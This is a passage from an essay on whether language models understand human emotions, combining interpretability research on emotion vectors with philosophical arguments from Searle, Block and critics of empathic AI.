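The vectors for "happy" and "sad" pointed in opposite directions in Claude, but not in any of Jeong's models. This may be because small models organise emotions less clearly, or because of Jeong's method. Jeong subtracted the activations for neutral text, which keeps whatever all emotional text has in common and makes the vectors more alike. Sofroniew and colleagues removed this shared part by subtracting the average for all emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) did find a clear positive-to-negative dimension in two fairly small models, Apertus-8B and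 Gemma-4-E4B.

The best evidence that models rely on such representations comes from models that process images as well as text. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for six emotions from stories and, separately, from pictures. The story vector and picture vector for the same emotion pointed in fairly different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.15 to 0.31 (1 means the same direction). Yet adding a story vector changed how the models interpreted a face, much as adding a picture vector did.

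The effect was also specific, since steering one of the models, Qwen3-VL, changed the predicted emotion for 47% of faces but the predicted gender for only 2%. Removing the space spanned by the six vectors damaged emotion recognition much more than removing a random space of the same size. The models therefore seem to use the information in these vectors when they recognise an emotion, which adding vectors alone could not show.

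Detecting empathy in a reply is different from detecting emotion in a user, and it doesn't guarantee control over the reply. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found directions for expressed empathy that a probe could read, but adding them had only a partial effect, or no measurable effect, on automated empathy scores. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), steering towards empathy worked in 94.4% of cases in one model without safety training, but steering away from it made the output break down. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) extracted a separate direction for each of the three parts of the EPITOME scale, so developers could strengthen one without the others.

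### What word associations can explain

Probes may succeed largely through word associations, as the fastText classifier did on EmpatheticDialogues. Stories about grief share words such as "funeral" and "tears", even when none mentions grief. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how much such associations can explain by averaging static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near.

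The stories, from an independent replication that used Anthropic's prompt, covered twelve emotions without naming them. The averaged vectors identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, against 8% for random guessing. Successful probing on stories like these is therefore poor evidence that a model understands them. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected simple word representations to show a similar arrangement of emotions.

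In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) tested whether emotions can be identified more accurately from a language model's internal activations than from the words alone. They probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on ten emotions from EmpatheticDialogues. The best probe was 63.6% accurate, while a classifier based on weighted word counts reached 54.6%. Most of the probe's success could therefore come from vocabulary, though the model did add something.

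They also found that the user's emotion was less active in replies than in the user's message. Average similarity fell from 0.239 to 0.125. It fell most for "furious" and rose slightly for "grateful". The researchers say the replies only partly preserve the user's emotion, but they measured something closer to emotional mirroring, so the drop for "furious" may reflect suitably calm replies.

Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't explain the Tylenol test, where the words barely change, and that the comparison doesn't cover steering. The Tylenol test and steering matter more as evidence than the size of the story collection or the number of emotions a probe can tell apart.

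### Before and after empathy training

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how a model represents the user's emotion before and after empathy training. The closest work is on more general training or different directions.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The emotion vectors were largely in place beforehand, which suggests that predicting human text is enough to produce them. The training made "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active just before replies, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. When an isolated user said that Claude was the first presence that really listened, the trained model's reply was more direct about the danger of cutting off family, although "loving" and "empathetic" were highly active both before and after training.

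These shifts may not generalise to other models. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared Gemma models before and after instruction tuning. "Sympathetic" was among the emotions whose activity fell most, and the changes were at most weakly related to those in Claude.

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) compared four models before and after training on warm replies. They measured the overlap between the directions for warmth and for complying with harmful requests, neither of which represents what the user feels. The overlap shrank in all four models, even though the training made two of them easier to talk into harmful answers. It fell from 0.846 to 0.029 in Llama-3.1-8B and started below 0.08 in the others.

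RLVER would be a good subject for the missing study because its trained models and their starting model are both available. Researchers could extract the directions that represent the other speaker's emotion from each model and test them on messages that differ in one important detail. They might find little change, given the results of the RLVER audit and the experiment with validation-seekers. Empathy training may mostly change how a model uses information it already had.

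### Represented but not understood?

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still deny that the model understands the owner's grief, because something can contain information about grief without understanding it, as a sympathy card does.

The usual reply is that, unlike a card, a model's representation of an emotion affects what the model does next. That difference is real, but causal influence alone is weak evidence of understanding, because an emotion vector can make "sorry" more likely without helping the model work out anything about the person. GPT-2's emotion vectors influence its output, and affective decoding, a 2021 method, builds in that influence by feeding an emotion directly into the choice of each word.

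A representation's effects matter more. In experiments by Xing and colleagues, adding the representation of "anger" or "fear" while a model processed an image of a face also made it more likely to choose "dangerous" over "safe", and adding "happiness" did the reverse. The effect therefore extended slightly beyond naming the emotion, although "anger" and "dangerous" are closely associated words.

A harder test would leave the dog owner's message unchanged and switch only the model's representation of her emotion, from grief to relief. If the reply became more cheerful but still suggested putting the bed in a cupboard for a month, the representation would be controlling little more than tone. If the model offered to find a shelter that could use the bed, it would be using the representation to work out what she needs. Philosophers could still disagree about whether that amounts to understanding,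 but the model would be doing more than producing a stock condolence.

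## Does understanding an emotion require feeling or more than imitation?

Suppose a model passed that test by offering to find a shelter that could use the dog's bed. Some philosophers would still deny that it understood the owner, either because it feels nothing or because it only manipulates symbols. Other critics would say that its sympathy is worth little because it gives up nothing by offering it. On a rival view, a model understands her grief if it can draw the right conclusions from it.

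### The argument from feeling

The simplest form of this argument has two premises: understanding distress requires the capacity to feel it, and language models feel nothing. Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) come close to making this argument in *Computer says "No"*. They write that responding empathetically requires both identifying an emotion and feeling it, and that no AI system can do either. They suggest that people can identify each other's emotions partly because they have emotions of their own.

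A strong version of the first premise would require you to have had the same feeling yourself. Danziger and colleagues tested something close to this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), a study of people with congenital insensitivity to pain, who grow up with little of the pain that others get from cuts, burns and falls. When these patients rated verbal descriptions of painful situations, their knowledge of other people's pain did not differ from that of a comparison group. They were also about as likely to see pain in a face. But they gave lower and more variable ratings to videos of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted.

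So people can know a good deal about a feeling they have hardly ever had, presumably from what others say and do. The Psychologist reports that Danziger's team later scanned patients' brains while they watched clips showing people in pain. The more empathetic patients had more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective, and the researchers suggested that this compensated for being unable to simulate the pain.

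A language model mostly works from descriptions, which the patients handled well. The video result suggests that a model might fail when someone's words don't express their distress. For example, the dog's owner might write only, "Vet came at nine. How do I cancel his insurance?" A model that only explains the cancellation form may have underestimated her distress, as the patients underestimated pain.

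However, the patients could still feel fear, grief and other kinds of distress, so they don't refute the weaker premise that you need to be able to feel *something*. People who read emotions well without caring don't refute it either, because they also have feelings of their own. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) asserts that psychopathic patients are very good at cognitive empathy. It cites no study, though the research that Cuff and colleagues reviewed points the same way. No human case is likely to settle whether the weaker premise is true, because nobody who can answer a researcher's questions has gone through life feeling nothing.

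One could also object that "understand" is ambiguous. It can mean knowing what grief feels like, which a model without feelings wouldn't, or knowing that the owner is grieving, why the bed is the hardest thing to look at, and what might help. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* makes a related point about medicine, where people usually define empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Requiring an AI to feel as well sets a higher standard than health care usually sets for its own staff. A defender of the argument could reply that someone who had never felt anything bad wouldn't grasp *how* bad a loss is, and the video ratings give that reply some support.

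The premise that models feel nothing is also open to dispute. Curry and Cercas Curry mostly assume it. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, defend the prospect of artificial empathy but still think it reasonable to assume that AI has no feelings. The emotion vectors in Claude don't settle whether models feel anything, and neither do a chatbot's statements about itself. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, report a response from ChatGPT that it couldn't share feelings the way humans do. But training shapes such statements, so a denial of feelings is as weak as evidence as a claim to have them would be.

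If models turned out to have feelings, the argument would fail, but that wouldn't show that they understand anyone, because people have feelings and still often misread each other.

### Attention and the wish to help

Tagesson and Stenseke cite Montemayor and colleagues for the point that AI lacks subjective experience. But Montemayor and colleagues rest their case on something else. They accept that AI may become quite good at cognitive empathy, and they even write that the giver of empathy "needs no qualitative states", meaning no particular inner feelings. (This sits awkwardly with their claim elsewhere that empathy grows out of "biologic experiences".)

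They argue that a good doctor imagines how the situation feels to this patient and adjusts as the patient's emotions shift. This takes attention, which the doctor directs out of a wish to help the patient. An AI system has no such wish, in their view, so it can pick out what matters to a patient only by accident. They think this would apply even to a conscious machine built from chips, because it would lack the social motivation.

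They support the starting point with research on patients. Patients often hint at a worry before they disclose it, and they reveal more to a doctor who seems attuned to them. They are also more likely to follow treatment if they trust the doctor, which matters because patients don't follow about half of medical recommendations. People with cancer cope better if they sensed empathy when they heard the diagnosis.

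But all three benefits depend on what the patient perceives, and the rating studies suggest that a machine can create that perception. Montemayor and colleagues would call this deception. They argue that simulated empathy triggers responses in the patient "that should not be triggered", because nobody is attuned to the patient. That is a reason not to use simulated empathy, but it doesn't show that the machine misjudged what the patient felt.

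The weakest step is the claim that a machine could succeed only by accident. A pocket calculator has no wish to get sums right, but its design makes its answers reliable. Training could likewise make a model reliable at identifying what worries a patient. Montemayor and colleagues could reply that a model learns to identify whatever its reward favours, and RLVER's reward favoured pleasing the user. That is a good reason to distrust RLVER's reward, but it isn't an obstacle in principle, because developers can change a reward.

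They also borrow a point from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. I don't learn that I am sad by noticing that my head is hanging, so I can't be recognising your sadness by matching your hanging head to something I once observed about myself. They argue that empathy is more direct than this, and that AI could only match other people's expressions to its own internal states. But this describes language models poorly, because they learn about sadness from what people have written and have no bodily expressions of their own to compare.

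### The argument from imitation

The psychologist Desmond Ong says in an article from the Association for Psychological Science that AI "has learned all the right things to say". Sceptics often conclude that it only repeats them. Curry and Cercas Curry call chatbots' empathetic replies "only performative".

How someone learned an ability doesn't settle what the ability is, though. Children first say "sorry" because an adult makes them, and trainee counsellors start with phrases from a handbook. Some never get further, while others come to mean what they say. You can only tell which by looking at what they can do now, and the same applies to a model that learned by predicting words.

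This objection doesn't apply to an argument by the philosopher John Searle, which concerns what a program is and not how it came about. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out angrily without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's program could answer "no" because it had stored information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

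Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out in response to the ones that come in, going by their shapes alone. Without his knowing it, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and the ones he passes out are answers. With good enough rules, his answers would be as good as a native speaker's, yet he wouldn't understand a word. He says that the argument applies equally to ELIZA. Applied to a language model, it runs as follows:

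1. A model works by following formal rules, which deal with symbols and not with what they mean.
2. A person could follow the same rules, and produce the same replies, without understanding them.
3. Following the rules is therefore not enough for understanding.
4. The model has nothing else that would give it understanding.

For a modern model, the rules Searle follows would be arithmetic. A model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so at one operation per second, Searle would take about 440 years to produce the first token of a condolence. He could do all the calculations without learning that the condolence was for the death of a dog.

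One objection to the first premise is that a model's numbers do have meaning, since researchers can read grief from them. Searle would answer that the meaning is in the researchers' minds. Emotion vectors also affect what the model writes, whether or not anyone reads them, but Searle could treat that as one number changing another.

The best-known objection, the "systems reply", is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the system as a whole, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone says that a Chinese-speaking subsystem in him understands, he replies that it knows only which squiggle follows which, whereas the part of him that speaks English knows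 that the story is about hamburgers. He adds that the only reason to believe in such a subsystem is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding. By the same reasoning, he says, we would have to credit his stomach with understanding, because we can describe digestion as information processing too.

Searle's stomach example fairly challenges anyone who counts all information processing as understanding, but a stomach can't answer questions about a story, as the Chinese room can. His reply that he could memorise the rules is less convincing. Suppose someone memorised a chess program written entirely as arithmetic and used it to beat a grandmaster by post, without knowing that the numbers stood for chess moves. Asking that person about chess wouldn't show how well the program plays. Likewise, Searle could run the memorised rules without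 understanding Chinese, but he needs a further reason to conclude that nothing he is running understands it.

He also makes the system sound small when he scoffs at the idea that a person plus "bits of paper" could understand. A letter writer in The New York Review of Books complained that he was ridiculing the systems reply. The parameters of that 7-billion-parameter model would fill 7 million pages at a thousand numbers to a page. Size alone doesn't prove understanding, but it is a reason not to rely on what seems obvious when we picture a man with a notebook.

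In reply to other objections, Searle says that putting the computer inside a robot with a camera would only give it more symbols. He also says that a program that copied every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain wouldn't understand Chinese, because water pipes and valves could do the same without understanding it. By that standard, even a perfect simulation of the brain of the owner's oldest friend wouldn't understand her grief, so no change to a chatbot's training could make it understand.

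Searle thinks that brains are machines and that other materials might also produce understanding, just as some chemical other than chlorophyll might support photosynthesis. In his view, understanding depends on having the brain's "causal powers", but he doesn't say which powers those are, which makes it hard to check whether a computer lacks them.

Searle considers the objection that we only know other people understand from their behaviour. He says that this misses the point, because the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they have it. He accepts that we would find it "irresistible" to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a human, but he thinks we would stop once we learned that it was running a program.

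### The argument from cost

People might still prefer a friend's sympathy to a machine's even if the machine understood them just as well. In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, Perry (2023) argues that someone's empathy shows that you matter to them because empathy is demanding and limited. AI's sympathy can't show this because AI "entails no emotional or time cost" (quoted by Tagesson and Stenseke). Perry's *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that a person's empathy leads us to expect future closeness and commitment, and that it does this less well once empathy takes little effort.

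None of this concerns whether the other party knows what you feel. Suppose a friend sits up all night with the dog's owner but thinks she is upset about the vet's bill. The friend's empathy takes great effort, but it is mistaken. A neighbour might understand exactly how she feels and spend ten seconds texting her, "Don't let anyone make you wash his blanket yet." One can accept all of Perry's premises and still think that a chatbot knows why the owner can't face the bed. Tagesson and Stenseke cite Perry among those who accept that AI can identify human emotions. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* also expects AI to do well at recognising emotional states, but calls a reply that seems to share them untruthful.

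Tagesson and Stenseke doubt that empathy is valuable because of the time and effort it takes. They cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathetic and more likely to hug someone from another group. They argue that the people hugged would hardly value the hug less if they learned that this belief had prompted it. They may be right, but the hug still took some time, and somebody chose to give it.

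They also deny that AI must treat everyone alike, and imagine an algorithm tuned to one person, who would matter to it more than anyone else. But if a company gave every customer such an algorithm, being favoured by it would show only that the customer had signed up. Their last objection is that attitudes can change. In one experiment, people who were told that an AI had caring motives found it more empathetic than people who were told that it was manipulative or had no motives. This shows that a description can easily change people's impression of an AI, even if the description is false.

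Inzlicht and colleagues ask whether AI's expressions of empathy do people good, leaving aside whether AI can have empathy. They think these expressions could, and see it as partly an advantage that they take a chatbot no effort. A chatbot doesn't tire or avoid strangers. In their trials, ChatGPT also didn't favour particular ethnic or religious groups, though they tested this with their own prompts, so the result is suggestive at best. People are also often more willing to confide in a virtual agent than in a person.

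They also warn that someone used to tireless sympathy may find friends disappointing, and that people who leave the comforting to AI may get worse at it, as drivers who rely on GPS may get worse at finding their way. They add that unconditional sympathy could encourage someone to exploit a partner, and they consider it dishonest to offer machine empathy without telling people what it is.

The critics wrote a joint letter, *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), whose ten signatories include Perry and all three philosophers who argued that AI lacks the wish to help. The question in its title resembles an older one from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked while you floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, because they want real friends and not just the experience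 of having them. If the owner wants somebody to care that her dog is dead, feeling cared for isn't all she wants. But a person who knows she is talking to a chatbot isn't in the position of someone in Nozick's machine, and she may reasonably want the comfort anyway.

What people need also depends on the setting. According to *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024), feeling cared for seems to matter to health outcomes in psychotherapy and in treatment for chronic illness, but an AI care assistant can be useful even if people don't feel cared for. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* holds that patients are entitled to a relationship in which they and the clinician recognise each other as persons, and that this is more basic than empathy.

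Curry and Cercas Curry make the broadest case against empathetic chatbots, and their case does depend on whether chatbots understand emotions. They argue that emotions carry information and move people to act. If your boss passes over the best candidate because of her gender, your anger may lead you to complain, and a chatbot that soothes you has done harm. Whether to calm or encourage an emotion depends on whether it fits the facts, rests on good reasons, is wise to act on and is morally decent. Pride in a nephew's maths result doesn't fit the facts if he cheated. It also depends on the person, because a good friend might encourage anger in someone who never stands up for herself. They say that chatbots can't make these judgements because they can't understand emotions, and that nobody can hold a chatbot responsible when it gets them wrong.

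The dog's owner felt guilty about a spoonful of rice that almost certainly did no harm, and she might also feel guilty about keeping her brother from saying goodbye. Reassuring her about the rice would be kind and accurate, but soothing her guilt about her brother could mean he never gets an apology. A model that treated both simply as guilt to be reduced would be doing what Curry and Cercas Curry fear.

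But they assume that a chatbot can't tell such cases apart, which researchers could test. Even if chatbots can, their point about responsibility would still hold. They also acknowledge that validating emotions may help in psychotherapy or education, which weakens their conclusion that regulating people's emotions has no place in conversational AI.

### The argument from use

Some people think understanding is an ability, so for them testing would be enough to show whether a model has it. On this view, understanding a person's state means drawing the right conclusions from it in new situations. A model that can do that understands, whatever it is made of and whether or not it feels anything. Weizenbaum was close to this view in 1966, when he took valid conclusions as the sign of understanding. So were the researchers who credited Schank's program with understanding the angry diner.

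Suppose a week after the dog's death, the vet sends a reminder that his vaccinations are due, and the owner asks a model to write a reply. A model that understood her grief might keep the message short and ask the vet to take the dog off the mailing list. If she were relieved by the death because the dog kept biting her son, she would need much less care. No list of emotion labels covers vaccination reminders, so the model has to work out how her grief should affect the reply.

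On this view, understanding comes in degrees. A model might predict well how most owners feel but be bad at noticing the one who copes by making jokes. The poor scores on AttuneBench give some reason to suspect this. Searle also accepts degrees, and says that his German is worse than his French. But he says a computer understands nothing, and he would say that the man in the room could write the letter to the vet without knowing what a vet is. People who hold the use view generally answer with the systems reply, so the two sides can agree on everything the room does and still disagree about whether it understands.

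Someone who thinks that understanding requires feeling could object that the letter shows only knowledge *about* grief. Defenders of the use view can reasonably reply that if having felt grief helps you draw better conclusions, a model without feelings should do worse somewhere, and we can look for where. If having felt grief doesn't change any conclusion, its absence doesn't affect how well the model can help her.

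The philosopher Ned Block raised a harder problem in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up its replies. Programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could fit into a set time, such as an hour. Each time you type something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. It would answer the owner's message, the vet's reminder and any trick question as well as the programmers could. But it only searches a list, and any understanding belongs to the programmers.

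Nobody could build Block's machine. If a conversation ran to 100 words and ten different words made sense at each point, the machine would have to store $10^{100}$ conversations, while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If it could give all the right answers without understanding, then understanding doesn't consist of giving right answers. He concluded that whether a system understands also depends on how it produces its answers.

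A defender of the use view can accept this and keep most of the view. The lookup machine never draws a conclusion in a new situation, because its programmers have already covered every situation it will encounter. A system with limited storage has to apply what it has learned about grief to cases that nobody wrote down. The defender can therefore require that a system's conclusions come from information about the person's state that it reuses across situations. Replies alone can then no longer prove understanding, so researchers also have to examine how the system produces them.

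The 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, far too little to list every possible conversation, as Block's machine does. But a language model can still look up some of its answers, such as a stock condolence or the answer to a test question that was in its training data. Switching the represented emotion from grief to relief would help to show whether an answer was looked up. Block's machine would have nothing to switch, because it stores each conversation separately and nothing in it represents her grief across all of them.

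These positions call for different evidence, and some of them aren't about understanding at all:

| Position | What it counts as understanding | What could change its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding requires feeling | Knowing an emotion partly through feelings of one's own | Good evidence that models feel, or that they judge distress well when nothing in the message expresses it |
| Montemayor and colleagues | For empathy, following a person's emotions out of a wish to help; they grant that AI may recognise emotions | Evidence that a model has such a wish, which they consider impossible |
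| Searle | Knowing what the words mean, which takes the causal powers of a brain | Evidence that a computer has those powers, but no test score alone |
| Perry | Leaves this aside and asks what makes empathy valuable | For the value of empathy, evidence that people treasure it just as much when it costs nothing |
| Inzlicht and colleagues | Leave this aside and ask whether people benefit | For the benefit, evidence that users end up lonelier or worse at comforting others |
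| Curry and Cercas Curry | Grasping an emotion well enough to judge whether it is reasonable | Reliable judgements about when to soothe someone, though nobody could hold the chatbot responsible |
| Use, judged by replies | Drawing the right conclusions in new situations | Replies that stay the same when the cause of a feeling changes |
| Use, with Block's condition | Drawing those conclusions from reusable information about the person's state | Signs that the model is recalling stored answers, or that switching the represented emotion changes only the tone |
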